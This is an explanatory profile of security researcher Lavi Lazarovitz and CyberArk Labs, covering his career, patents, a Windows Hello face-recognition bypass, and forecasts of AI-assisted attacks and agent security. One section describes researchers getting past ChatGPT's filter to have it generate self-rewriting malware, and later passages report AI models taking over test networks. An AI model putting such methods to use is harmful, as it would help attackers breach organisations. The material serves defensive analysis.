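# Lavi Lazarovitz: career, research and public views on AI security

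## Who is Lavi Lazarovitz, and how did he come to lead CyberArk's research team?

Lavi Lazarovitz is an Israeli security researcher who led the research team of CyberArk Labs, the unit of the software company CyberArk that studies how attackers get into organisations and what they do once inside. He served in the Israeli Air Force as a pilot and an intelligence officer. He joined CyberArk around 2014 and was its vice president of cyber research by July 2023. The American security company Palo Alto Networks bought CyberArk in February 2026.

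Since 2023 Lazarovitz has spoken regularly for CyberArk about how attackers can use artificial intelligence and how they can turn a company's own AI systems against it. He has first-hand experience of the attacks he describes. In *Why agentic AI is changing the security risk equation* (2025), an episode of CyberArk's podcast, he described how his team set up and attacked AI agents, which are services built on a language model that carry out tasks by using tools and accounts, with limited human direction. The team then worked with CyberArk's developers so that a forthcoming product would stop the same attacks. The episode also promoted that product, and CyberArk sold the defence he recommends. Most public information about his career also comes from CyberArk, through its podcast and blog, or from short biographies on the sites of conferences and trade publications.

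### What CyberArk sells

Udi Mokady and Alon Cohen founded CyberArk in Israel in 1999. By 2024 it had about 3,800 employees and about $1 billion in revenue. It sold mainly to banks, energy companies, retailers, healthcare providers and governments. Its software controls who and what can log in to an organisation's systems and how much they can do there.

Suppose a dental practice keeps its appointments, patient records and payroll on one network. The receptionist logs in with a name and a password. That account is an identity, which means any account or credential holder that a system recognises and grants access, whether a person, a program or an AI agent. Every night a backup program copies the patient records to another server. It logs in with a stored key, without anyone typing a password, which makes it a machine identity. An identity's entitlements are its permissions, which determine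 what it can read, change or run. The receptionist's entitlements cover little beyond the calendar. The technician who looks after the computers can install software, reset passwords and open every file, which security specialists call privileged access.

Now a thief tricks the receptionist into giving away the password. The calendar is worth little, but the thief finds the backup program's key in a file on the front-desk computer, uses it to reach the patient records, and discovers that it also opens payroll. Moving from the first compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation is called lateral movement. The practice could have limited the damage by following the rule of least privilege, which gives each identity only the permissions its task needs. The thief would still have reached the patient records, because the backup program has to read them, but the key would not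 have opened payroll.

Programs with their own credentials far outnumber people. Palo Alto Networks put the ratio at more than 80 machine identities to each human one when it announced that it had completed its purchase of CyberArk. This is a vendor's figure, and CyberArk had already used it at its 2025 customer conference. Lazarovitz regards an AI agent as a mixture of machine and human identities. It needs credentials around the clock, like a backup program, but it may also work inside a person's browser with that person's permissions. CyberArk already sold controls for logins and permissions, so AI agents fell within its business and its research team's work.

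### From flight planning to security research

Lazarovitz traces his interest in hacking to his work as an intelligence officer. In a July 2022 podcast interview, CyberArk's *Cyber Attack Cycle Deconstruction w/ Lavi Lazarovitz*, he said he had helped plan missions in which aircraft fly close to the ground to avoid detection. At that height a crew has almost no time to react, so the planners had to find every obstacle and threat beforehand. They studied satellite images of the land beneath the route and marked anything that could endanger the aircraft. He said some routes were 3,000 or 4,000 kilometres long.

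The unit's intelligence partners once delivered a map with all the obstacles already marked, which saved the planners a lot of time. Lazarovitz did not know where the information came from, but he assumed that "cyber warriors" had taken it. When he left the Air Force some years later, he wanted to find out how such people worked. He said in the same interview that he had no childhood story of cracking a computer game. He is the only source for the map story, which he told about a decade after the event.

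He added that two famous software flaws, Heartbleed and Shellshock, made him even more curious. Heartbleed was a fault in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, and Shellshock was a fault in a command program on Linux and Mac computers that let attackers run their own commands. Lazarovitz said he thought both dated from 2012 or 2013, but they became public in 2014, Heartbleed in April and Shellshock in September. The podcast's host said Lazarovitz had been at CyberArk for almost eight years, which suggests he started in the second half of 2014, and he had held another security job before that. Unless that job lasted only a few months, he was already working in security when the flaws became public, so they could have strengthened his interest but not started it. The years he gave may instead be when he left the Air Force, though no source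 gives that date.

It is also unclear whether he served for eleven or twelve years. He told the interviewer twelve, but four biographies give eleven: AusCERT's *The Great Escape* (2019), a programme entry for a talk at an Australian security conference, and three undated pages titled *Lavi Lazarovitz*, from InfoconDB, RSA Conference and SecurityInfoWatch. The four share whole sentences and are probably based on a text that he or CyberArk supplied, so their agreement is little extra evidence. Rounding would explain the difference. All four describe him as a pilot as well as an intelligence officer, whereas in the interview he spoke only of the intelligence work.

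AusCERT and InfoconDB both list a master's degree in computer science and cryptography for Lazarovitz. Neither gives the university or the year, so it is unclear whether he studied during or after his service. InfoconDB also lists the CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional), a general certificate for experienced security staff.

His first known job in the industry was at Fireblade, where he led a professional services team of web security engineers. Such teams typically set up and adjust a supplier's product for its customers, so he probably worked more on defending websites than on looking for unknown flaws. The biographies from RSA Conference and SecurityInfoWatch list the job without dates.

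Lazarovitz first appears at CyberArk as the leader of a small team. InfoconDB lists it as "Group Charlie", a team working on the security of emerging technologies. The team looked for vulnerabilities, wrote for security magazines and blogs, and built prototypes and proofs of concept, which are small programs that show that an attack works. AusCERT described his team in nearly the same words in 2019, without naming it, so the two entries probably date from the same period. By July 2022 he was head of security research.

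An undated SecurityInfoWatch entry lists him as senior director of cyber research. He may have held that title before becoming "head of security research", or held both at once, since one is a grade and the other describes a function. In CyberArk's *How Generative AI is Reshaping Cyber Threats* (2023), the host introduced him as vice president of cyber research. He had the same title in March 2025, in CyberArk's *Building Trust in AI Agents* (2025), and again that November.

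### How CyberArk Labs works

CyberArk describes the Labs staff as white hat hackers (people who attack systems to make them safer), intelligence experts and security leaders. They concentrate on "post-exploit methods", meaning what an intruder does after the first break-in, for example once a receptionist at a dental practice has given away a password. CyberArk's products are most useful at this stage, so the unit's research has matched the company's commercial interest from the start.

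In July 2022 Lazarovitz divided the Labs into three units. His own, the research unit, takes the attacker's perspective and looks for weaknesses that criminals or spies are likely to use soon. An innovation team in the same offices develops new defences, some of them against gaps that the researchers have found. The third team brings new technologies into CyberArk.

Lazarovitz said the research unit's main difficulty was deciding where to look. It was then studying decentralised identity, in which people hold their own credentials and a shared ledger such as a blockchain helps others to check them. An attacker could target the ledger, the wallet on a user's phone or the protocols that connect them, and a small team cannot examine everything. He had the team copy real attackers, who take the easiest route, and search for the weakest point first. Many of his researchers had done offensive work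 in military intelligence before they joined. They also traded findings with other research groups in Israel and abroad, and complained to one another about failed projects, since a researcher can read thousands of lines of code and find nothing. When a major attack breaks out, the unit puts such projects aside and follows a prepared plan that assigns people to take the malicious software apart and report on the techniques behind it.

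The unit reports flaws in other companies' products through responsible disclosure, which means telling the maker first and withholding the details until the maker has produced a fix and customers have had a chance to install it. Lazarovitz recalled that makers used to sue researchers or ask them to keep quiet, which could leave the flaw unfixed and customers unaware of it.

He also objected to how makers of security software classify the flaws that researchers report. If a flaw in a security program lets an attacker gain higher privileges on the computer, everyone calls it a vulnerability. But if an attacker finds a way to stop the program from detecting a certain kind of malware, some makers treat this as a mere bypass, give it a lower priority or don't count it as a vulnerability at all. Lazarovitz wanted the industry to take such cases more seriously because data and applications no longer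 sit behind one clear boundary. Makers can argue that no detection program catches everything and that counting every miss as a vulnerability would bury the serious flaws, but customers who rely on the program are exposed either way.

In the July 2023 CyberArk interview, Lazarovitz said the Labs represent the attacker inside the company. When product teams design a new feature, the researchers tell them how an attacker would try to defeat it. When a new technology spreads, the researchers try to break it, for instance by escaping from a container (a sealed-off compartment in which a program runs) or getting past a face-recognition login. Even failed attempts teach them where the technology is open to attack.

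He said his job has three parts. He directs the research, which means choosing the technologies and login protocols that deserve the team's time. He does what he called storytelling, explaining very technical findings to colleagues and other security specialists in terms of their everyday work. He also manages objectives, making sure the research has what CyberArk calls "impact". That last part must be awkward, because he said in the same conversation that research seldom shows immediate value and that his team sometimes knows it has found something but cannot exploit it.

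By 2023 Lazarovitz was choosing, explaining and answering for research that other people largely carried out, which limits how much of the Labs' work can be credited to him personally. In interviews he usually says "we", and the host of the 2023 episode credited a well-known experiment with ChatGPT and malware to a member of his team, Eran Shimony.

### The purchase by Palo Alto Networks

Palo Alto Networks announced on 30 July 2025 that it would buy CyberArk for about $25 billion, and completed the purchase on 11 February 2026. CyberArk's shareholders were due $45.00 in cash and 2.2005 Palo Alto Networks shares for each share they held. Nikesh Arora, Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, justified the purchase by saying that the spread of AI agents would require companies to secure every identity, "human, machine, and agent". The company wanted to extend the controls that CyberArk had built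 for a small number of administrators to everyone and everything with an account. It promised to keep selling CyberArk's products separately while building their functions into its own. Directly after the purchase, it laid off hundreds of CyberArk employees, about a tenth of the staff.

In May 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) introduced a successor platform, Idira, at IMPACT, the customer conference where Lazarovitz had given a keynote on attackers' use of AI three years earlier. Idira applies zero standing privileges by default, which means an identity has permissions only for the duration of a task. Lazarovitz had recommended the same arrangement for AI agents the previous winter.

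The research unit seems to have survived the change of owner in some form. According to Palo Alto Networks' undated profile *Peretz Regev*, Regev is the chief product and technology officer for identity security, and his responsibilities include "Research Labs", most likely the former CyberArk Labs. Lazarovitz's last documented title, vice president of cyber research at CyberArk Labs, appears in *AI agents and identity risks* (Lazarovitz, 2025), a blog post dated 4 December 2025, ten weeks before the purchase went through. Whether he kept that position under the new owner is not publicly documented.

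## What has he researched, and where has he presented it?

Lazarovitz is named as an inventor on 14 US patents and has written a few articles. Members of his team published other research under their own names, and he explained some of it in talks and podcasts. The company's publicity often credits CyberArk Labs as a whole, which makes it hard to tell who did what.

### Patents

The US patent office granted the 14 patents between January 2018 and April 2024. Patent Leaderboard, a site that ranks inventors, places him fifth among 107 inventors at CyberArk. Companies often take out several patents on one invention, and his 14 appear from their titles to cover about seven inventions. He shares each patent with at least one colleague, and the patents don't show who contributed which idea.

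| Subject | Co-inventors | US patents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious activity in login traffic | Andrey Dulkin, Matan Hart, Yair Sade, Omer Benedict, Jessica Stanford | 4 (2018) |
| Network "hot spots" | Asaf Hecht | 2 (2018–2019) |
| Operational policies with differing structures | Tal Kandel | 3 (2020–2022) |
| Temporary access to sensitive assets for virtual machines and containers | Nimrod Stoler | 1 (2020) |
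| Adaptive responses on a user's computer | Roi Cohen, Doron Aharon Naim | 1 (2021) |
| Containers that can reach their host | Nimrod Stoler | 2 (2022–2024) |
| Memory management in virtual environments | Nimrod Stoler | 1 (2024) |

A patent means an examiner judged a method to be new. It is not evidence that the method works well or that anyone uses it.

The login patents go back to an application from May 2015, probably within a year of his arrival at CyberArk. They deal with intruders who use someone else's account. In many company networks, a central server gives each user an encrypted ticket at login, and the user's computer sends this ticket to other machines instead of a password. An intruder with a stolen or forged ticket looks like a legitimate user, and the encryption hides what the intruder does next.

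Dulkin and Lazarovitz (2018), in *Systems and methods for detecting and reacting to malicious activity*, proposed software that collects login messages from the network and identifies their usual characteristics, which include data from the tickets under the patent's first claim. The software compares each new message with earlier ones, or with data already known to be valid or invalid, to determine whether the message indicates an attack.

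Hart and Lazarovitz (2017) went further in *Detecting and Reacting to Malicious Activity in Decrypted Application Data*, describing software that obtains a key to open the ticket, for example from the network's central directory of accounts. The ticket contains a second key, which the software uses to decrypt the messages between the two machines and search them for harmful commands, malicious code or suspicious addresses. Intruders can no longer use encryption to hide their messages, but the software can read everyone's encrypted traffic, which makes it a valuable target.

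The hot spot patents address credential theft before it happens. When an administrator connects to a server or database, that machine may temporarily store the administrator's credentials. Lazarovitz and Hecht (2018), in *Actively identifying and neutralizing network hot spots*, call the machine a cold spot as long as everyone connected has the same level of privilege, because nobody would gain by stealing another's credentials. It becomes a hot spot when an account with a different level connects. Whoever controls the weaker account may then be able to copy the stronger credentials and use them for lateral movement.

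The software identifies a powerful account, such as a member of the administrators' group or one that can change other people's passwords. It records and monitors the machines the account connects to. If an account with a different level of privilege tries to connect to one of these machines, the software flags it and can raise an alert, change a password or end the session. Lazarovitz and Hecht objected that existing tools such as BloodHound, which maps routes through a network, run once and cannot act on what they find. Organisations can also prevent hot spots by dividing the network into tiers with separate accounts, but this is restrictive and any exception brings them back.

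The two inventors also described what is essentially zero standing privileges, in which a central system checks each request before granting any permissions. In the patent it was one option among several, and they did not claim it as their invention. Lazarovitz recommended the same arrangement for AI agents eight years after the November 2017 patent application.

In April 2018, Lazarovitz explained hot spots to a wider audience on CyberArk's blog. *Credential Theft Foresight* (Lazarovitz, 2018) describes an imaginary company where every employee is the administrator of their own laptop. To protect the servers, the IT department stops powerful accounts from opening remote desktop sessions on laptops. It then installs a service that updates software on the laptops and logs in with a server administrator's account. The service connects by a different protocol, so the ban doesn't apply to it.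 Each time it updates a laptop while the employee is logged in, an intruder on that laptop can steal the service's credentials and move on to the servers. The opportunity lasts only as long as the connection, so the security staff will probably miss it, but an intruder can wait for it. The update service is a machine identity with too much access, like the backup program at the dental practice.

With the post, CyberArk released a free tool for finding hot spots. It was called PreCog, after the film *Minority Report*, in which police arrest murderers before the crime. Lazarovitz compared the method to predictive policing in Santa Cruz and Chicago, which he said reduced crime, though he gave no evidence. The comparison is loose, since the tool finds places where a theft is possible and does not predict who will commit one. CyberArk (2018) credited the research to the Labs in a press release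 the same day. *CyberArk Labs Publishes New Privileged Credential Theft Research*, Industrial Cyber's version of the release, gives an average of 5.5 hot spots per organisation, a figure that comes from the vendor.

Stoler and Lazarovitz (2022), in *Securing privileged virtualized execution instances from penetrating a virtual host environment*, examined containers. Unlike virtual machines, which each have their own operating system, containers on the same computer share the core of one. A program in a container should not be able to reach the host, the computer it runs on. But developers can start a container in a privileged mode that gives it nearly all the host's powers, including access to its hard disk. Some do this because their software needs it, others do it by mistake, and an intruder in the development system could do it deliberately. In a cloud data centre, one host may serve many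 companies, so a single program that escapes its container could expose all of them.

In the patent, CyberArk criticised existing defences for watching what containers do, because a container that misbehaves may already have damaged the host. Stoler and Lazarovitz's software reads a container's settings before the container starts. It can give each risky setting a score and compare the result with a threshold. It then blocks the container, removes the excess powers, raises an alert or asks a manager for approval. It also checks for indirect routes, where a container with harmless settings has access to a privileged one. Reading the settings would not reveal a flaw in the shared operating system that could let an attacker escape from an ordinary container.

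### The Windows Hello research

Omer Tsarfati, a researcher at CyberArk Labs, found a way past the face recognition in Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in without a password. *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2021) describes how Windows accepted images from any compatible USB camera. A USB device identifies itself to the computer, and the USB standard has no way to verify that identity. Tsarfati built a device that identified itself as a suitable camera and sent recorded infrared images of the account's owner. Windows checked only the infrared images, so it let him in even though the colour images showed the cartoon character SpongeBob.

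Tsarfati attributed the weakness to the fact that anyone can photograph a user's face, while only the user knows their password. To exploit it, an attacker needed the victim's computer, a custom-built device and an infrared image of the victim. Tsarfati suggested that someone could take the image in a lift or from across a street, and that a determined attacker might do so to target a journalist or scientist. He had no evidence that anyone had used the method.

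The attack that the Labs demonstrated needed a real infrared image of the victim, which is much harder to get than a photograph from social media. On CyberArk's podcast in 2023, Lazarovitz first made the attack sound easier, saying that an attacker could take images of the victim from Facebook, for example, and feed them into the login process. He then explained that an AI model would have to convert an ordinary photograph to infrared, and that the team had tried this a little but the result "wasn't quite right". Tsarfati also believed the conversion was possible but had not tested it enough to be sure.

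The Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft on 23 March 2021, and Microsoft released a fix on 13 July. According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), the update made Windows accept only trusted cameras for face recognition. Users could also block all external cameras. Computers with Enhanced Sign-in Security turned on were safe, but the feature requires special hardware from the manufacturer.

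In a note of 4 August, CyberArk's researchers said an attacker could still copy an external camera that the computer already trusted. They wanted the computer to verify the camera itself before relying on its pictures. Later research by two other researchers, Osswald and David, who attacked the way Windows Hello stores face and fingerprint data, supports Microsoft's confidence in the special hardware. In Neowin's *Here's how hackers can trick Windows Hello into thinking it's you*, they said Enhanced Sign-in Security was very effective against their attack, but many existing computers lacked it, including laptops they had bought about eighteen months earlier.

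In 2022, Lazarovitz mentioned that the Labs were studying decentralised identity, but he gave no results. By late 2025, CyberArk's page for the Labs listed research on a Linux backdoor called Plague, cookie encryption in Google's Chrome browser and the web protocol HTTP/3, as well as AI models and agents.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Microsoft treated the Windows Hello bypass as a vulnerability. In 2022, Lazarovitz complained that security vendors in general don't always treat bypasses this way, for example when an attacker gets a forbidden application past a security program. He thought vendors should set priorities based on the circumstances in which customers use their products.

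Microsoft first published its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* in 2018. Under these criteria, it intends to release a fix or guidance for a flaw that is severe enough and defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature. A boundary separates parts of a system that have different levels of trust, such as two users' accounts. Microsoft lists Windows Hello among the features that qualify.

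Microsoft keeps a separate list of what it calls defence-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but have known limits by design. By default it does not release fixes for bypasses of these features, though it may improve the features in a later version. Microsoft reasons that a bypass poses no direct risk on its own, because the attacker must also find a flaw in a security boundary or trick someone into letting them in.

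This is a sensible way to limit repairs, and publishing the list shows customers which protections Microsoft commits to fixing. But CyberArk Labs studies what happens after a break-in, when the attacker has already met Microsoft's extra condition. At that point, a feature that blocks unknown programs may be the attacker's next obstacle.

Customers may also find the distinction hard to see. AppLocker and Windows Defender Application Control both stop unauthorised programs from running. Microsoft intends to fix ways around Application Control, with some exceptions, but by default it does not plan to fix ways around AppLocker. An administrator who chose AppLocker might reasonably expect Microsoft to fix those too. Microsoft could reduce the problem by showing the difference in the product itself, without treating every bypass as urgent.

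### Talks, articles and press

Lazarovitz's best-documented appearance at an independent conference was a talk called *The Great Escape* at AusCERT in Australia in 2019. The title suggests he spoke about escaping from containers, the subject of the patent he and Stoler had applied for that April. RSA Conference and InfoconDB also have speaker pages for him, but neither page names a talk. Tsarfati, not Lazarovitz, gave the Black Hat presentation on Windows Hello in August 2021.

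He also wrote an article for the business magazine Entrepreneur, *The Day the Polls Stand Still*, in which he treats elections as critical infrastructure and urges readers to think like an attacker and understand the attacker's motives. It probably appeared around the 2018 US midterm elections, since the file name of his portrait on the magazine's site contains the date 5 November 2018, the day before the vote. The trade magazine SecurityInfoWatch also has an author page for him.

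Press reports on the Windows Hello research named Tsarfati. The Record's *Windows Hello bypassed using infrared image* (2021) cited him on the fix, and Infosecurity Magazine (2021) quoted his remarks at Black Hat, noting that he had said little about how an attacker would get the infrared image. Biometric Update's *Biometric spoof of Windows Hello not really resolved* reported CyberArk's doubts about the fix. However, it confused the camera attack with "pass-the-PRT", a separate attack using stolen login tokens, which Tsarfati had mentioned as background.

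Most of Lazarovitz's other public appearances have been on CyberArk's own channels. He gave a keynote on attackers' use of AI at the company's IMPACT conference in Boston in 2023. CyberArk's website also has another keynote he gave, on AI agents, and a video on how attackers target identity systems. He appeared on the company's podcast at least four times between July 2022 and November 2025, and has written for its blog about hot spots and AI agents. The people who interviewed him or published his work on these channels were colleagues, who had little reason to challenge his findings or ask whether a customer needed the product.

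## What did he expect attackers to do with generative AI, and what happened?

In mid-2023 Lazarovitz expected generative AI to help attackers mainly before and during a break-in, by finding flaws, writing malware and deceiving employees. He was unsure how useful it would be once they were inside. Most of his predictions about the early stages had come true by late 2026. By then the best models could also take over a well-secured test network without human help, which he had not predicted.

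He presented the forecast in his IMPACT keynote and repeated it in his 8 June article *Analyzing 3 Offensive AI Attack Scenarios* (Lazarovitz, 2023) and in the CyberArk podcast interview that July.

### The forecast

Lazarovitz used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that divides an attack into 14 stages. The thief at the dental practice would go through several stages, including reconnaissance (finding out about the practice), initial access (tricking the receptionist) and lateral movement.

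Lazarovitz expected AI to matter most in three early stages of an attack. In reconnaissance, models would get better at recognising patterns in code that indicate a vulnerability. This would also help defenders, who could find hundreds or perhaps thousands of flaws before their software went into use. In the preparation stage, attackers would use AI to write malware. In initial access, they would use it to make phishing more convincing, including voice phishing ("vishing"). He said there was already evidence of attackers using AI in the early stages, but that this was not yet common.

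Once inside a network, attackers try to gain higher privileges, collect credentials and move to other machines. All three steps depend on compromised identities, and Lazarovitz expected that to continue. He wrote that it was "not yet clear" whether AI would help attackers with these steps, but he did expect it to help them hide from security software, because it could keep rewriting a malicious program's code.

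He attributed the sudden progress of AI to scale. In the interview, he said OpenAI's GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. In his article, he put GPT-2's count at 3 billion and called GPT-3 the latest version, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 almost three months earlier.

Lazarovitz recommended two kinds of defence. The first is stronger identity controls, such as asking for a second proof of identity when someone tries to reach sensitive data in an unusual way, and monitoring what people and programs do with their access. The second is what he called "malware-agnostic" protection, which does not depend on recognising a particular malicious program. For example, a computer could let only the browser open the file that keeps the user logged in to websites, so that an unknown program can't steal the file, however often the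 program's code changes. CyberArk sold both kinds of protection, but the reasoning is sound, because malware that rewrites itself still has to reach the same data.

He was less confident about using AI to detect AI. He thought tools that recognise AI-written code would become less effective within two or three years. He also recalled earlier enthusiasm for machine learning in threat detection, when the reality turned out to be "much more complicated".

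### The cloned voice and the generated faces

At IMPACT, Lazarovitz played a voice message he had generated with AI to imitate Udi Mokady, CyberArk's chairman. In it, the fake Mokady asked Lazarovitz for a recent research report and said he would see him soon at the conference. The podcast's host found the imitation a little primitive, but Lazarovitz said that in the right context he would have struggled to tell it from the real Mokady.

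He thought building this context was the hard part. The message was believable because it mentioned a real report and a real event that Lazarovitz knew about. A stranger would have to find such details first, and a voice message from an unknown number raises suspicion. He expected criminals to gather the details from social media and personal data sold on the dark web. He advised people to check the number, the channel and the wording, because a fake voice would eventually sound the same as a real one.

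The demonstration showed how easily someone could copy a voice in 2023, but not how many employees would fall for it. Lazarovitz's forecast that such fraud would become more common was safe, because he gave no figure and almost any increase would have proved him right. In his own article, he called deepfakes "already commonplace" and cited a warning from the head of the US Federal Trade Commission that AI was being used to "turbocharge" fraud. In early 2024, criminals used fake video and audio of a chief financial officer to steal about $25 million from the engineering company Arup.

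In July 2023 he said he would be surprised if a year passed without news of AI playing a part in at least one or two security incidents or breaches. The Arup theft came about seven months later, although it was a fraud rather than a computer break-in.

The keynote also covered face recognition. Researchers at Tel Aviv University had used AI to generate nine faces that together matched more than 60% of the faces in a database. CyberArk Labs put such images on a device like the one from its Windows Hello research and showed it unlocking a victim's computer. Lazarovitz wrote that an attacker would have a 60% chance of getting past facial recognition. That overstates the result, because the figure applies to one database of photographs. In the interview, Lazarovitz did not explain how the demonstration got past Windows Hello's infrared check or Microsoft's 2021 restrictions on cameras. He expected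 both the generated faces and the defences to improve but did not predict which would improve faster, so his forecast is too vague to test.

### The ChatGPT malware experiment

Eran Shimony, a principal security researcher at CyberArk Labs, began testing the limits of ChatGPT the day after its release in November 2022. He and Omer Tsarfati, who had found the way to bypass Windows Hello, used it to create polymorphic malware, which changes its code but keeps doing the same thing. They presented the work in a talk, *ChatGPT*, at the Hack in the Box security conference.

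Until then, polymorphic malware had mostly changed the encryption around its code. In *Hacking ChatGPT* (2023), a CyberArk podcast episode, Shimony explained that their program kept requesting new code from ChatGPT while it ran on the victim's computer. Each version might record keystrokes differently, which makes the program hard to catch with security software that looks for known code. ChatGPT's code did not always work, so the researchers added a part that tested it. They also had to get past the filter OpenAI built to stop ChatGPT from writing malicious code.

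The work took several weeks, part-time. Shimony thought that a government or a criminal organisation could do more in less time. But he had already found more than 100 vulnerabilities and had long experience with malware, and the team wrote the program's framework themselves. In his article, Lazarovitz called ChatGPT an "enthusiastic, yet naïve" developer. In one test, ChatGPT made up a password and wrote it into the code to decrypt stolen data.

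Lazarovitz concluded that evading detection this way was "viable". The experiment supports his conclusion, but it doesn't show how often commercial security software would miss such a program. The method left a trace because the malware had to contact OpenAI's servers. Shimony advised companies to treat any unexplained program that does so as a warning sign. Later in 2023, the security company Trend Micro examined ChatGPT and found that OpenAI had tightened the filters, which made this kind of misuse harder.

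### People against an AI agent

By 2025, Lazarovitz's team was using AI agents to look for vulnerabilities. In the November 2025 episode of CyberArk's podcast, he said his researchers had spent about a month and a half on a product and found four or five high-severity flaws, while one of these agents, working with a human operator, had run for about a week and found one.

The agent therefore found serious flaws about as fast as the team did. Later in the same answer, Lazarovitz said the team had worked for four or five weeks, which would make the two rates almost equal. But one flaw in one week could easily be luck. The comparison covered only one product, and Lazarovitz did not say how many researchers took part or whether the team had also found the agent's flaw. The operator also sorted through the agent's findings and adjusted its tests, and so deserves part of the credit.

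Lazarovitz did not present it as a success for AI, saying "we are not there yet" because the agent still needed a lot of manual work. He expected this to change very soon.

AI models have become better at security tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long human experts need for the security tasks that models can complete reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports results on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most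 difficult group.

The manual sorting that Lazarovitz complained about was harder to eliminate. When AISI used AI to analyse its own source code, many of the flaws reported as serious turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered, so a method that had seemed inexpensive took the most staff time.

### What models and attackers could do by late 2026

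In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so they could secure their software. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026). At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

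This fits Lazarovitz's forecast that AI would find flaws in large numbers, but the new model may not be the only reason so many were found. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program that people had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

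Epoch AI found a clearer advance in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend here, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. A working exploit also proves that a flaw is real, which reduces the sorting work. Palo Alto Networks, by then CyberArk's owner, said the newest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. It sells security products, but its claim still contrasts sharply with Lazarovitz's "not there yet" five months before the model's release.

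His doubts about the later stages of an attack held up less well. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Its network followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help.

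Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. A real attack on a company with alert staff would be harder. Even so, AI had clearly become useful to attackers after a break-in. Lazarovitz had only called this unclear, so the results made his forecast out of date but did not contradict it.

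Real attacks were less sophisticated. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported a warning issued by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November. Since September, the agency had seen many more attackers using software that lets AI agents find and exploit weaknesses. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with ordinary tools, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reported that some attacks gave the intruders a foothold from which people or AI agents could continue.

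These attacks bear out Lazarovitz's view that AI would speed up a familiar sequence of steps. The NCSC had reached a similar view in a 2025 assessment. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the NCSC named reconnaissance, vulnerability research, malware development and deceiving victims as the main uses of AI. Lazarovitz had given almost the same list two years earlier.

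Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that technology companies were fixing hundreds of newly discovered vulnerabilities in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that use them. By then, defenders may have gained more than attackers from AI's ability to find flaws.

Lazarovitz's forecast about malware is the hardest to judge. He wrote that automated attacks like the one in the ChatGPT experiment would become part of malware operations, but he didn't say when. The programs the NCSC described in November 2026 were noisy and easy to detect, unlike the stealthy malware he had in mind. The agency still expected AI-powered malware to become a serious threat and, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, thought it was likely to hit British infrastructure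 by 2028.

His advice on defence has held up better. The NCSC said that organisations could prevent nearly everything it had seen by following established good practice, and warned that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The backup program's key at the dental practice is this kind of weakness. Good practice goes well beyond identity controls, though, and includes prompt software updates. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, shared Lazarovitz's caution about AI as a defence. He expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet reliable enough.

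## What does he say about attacks on AI models and agents?

Lazarovitz argues that attackers will target AI systems for the access companies give them. Because attackers can often trick the model, he wants companies to limit what it can reach instead of relying on it to refuse. He developed this argument between 2024 and early 2026, as companies moved from chatbots to agents that carry out tasks. The argument is strongest for agents with permissions they don't need, and weaker for agents that can do harm with the permissions their job requires.

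### Automation needs trust

Lazarovitz (2024) wrote in *The Rise of the Machines and the Growing AI Identity Attack Surface* that trust is "at the heart of automation". He had made a similar case in a keynote, CyberArk's *Ex Machina* (2024), and explained it step by step that October in a podcast episode, CyberArk's *Jailbreaking AI* (2024). A company that automates a task has to let a program do it unsupervised. The program needs credentials for every system it uses, and an attacker who steals or misuses them gets the same access.

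He gave two precedents for the risk to AI services. Software companies use automated pipelines to test and release their code, and these pipelines need access to source code and cloud servers. Attackers have repeatedly targeted the pipelines, most famously in the SolarWinds attack. Companies later gave credentials to programs that do office work, such as copying data from forms into databases. He expected AI services to follow the same path, with wider access each year and more damage when an attack succeeds.

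In CyberArk's March 2025 podcast, he shortened the argument to "Automation equals trust" and added a recent case. Intruders had exploited a flaw in remote support software from BeyondTrust, a CyberArk competitor, and found a key that one of its background services used to log in. They used the key to get further in an attack on the US Treasury. A stolen key like this is often enough to log in, because a program can't confirm a login on a phone as an employee can.

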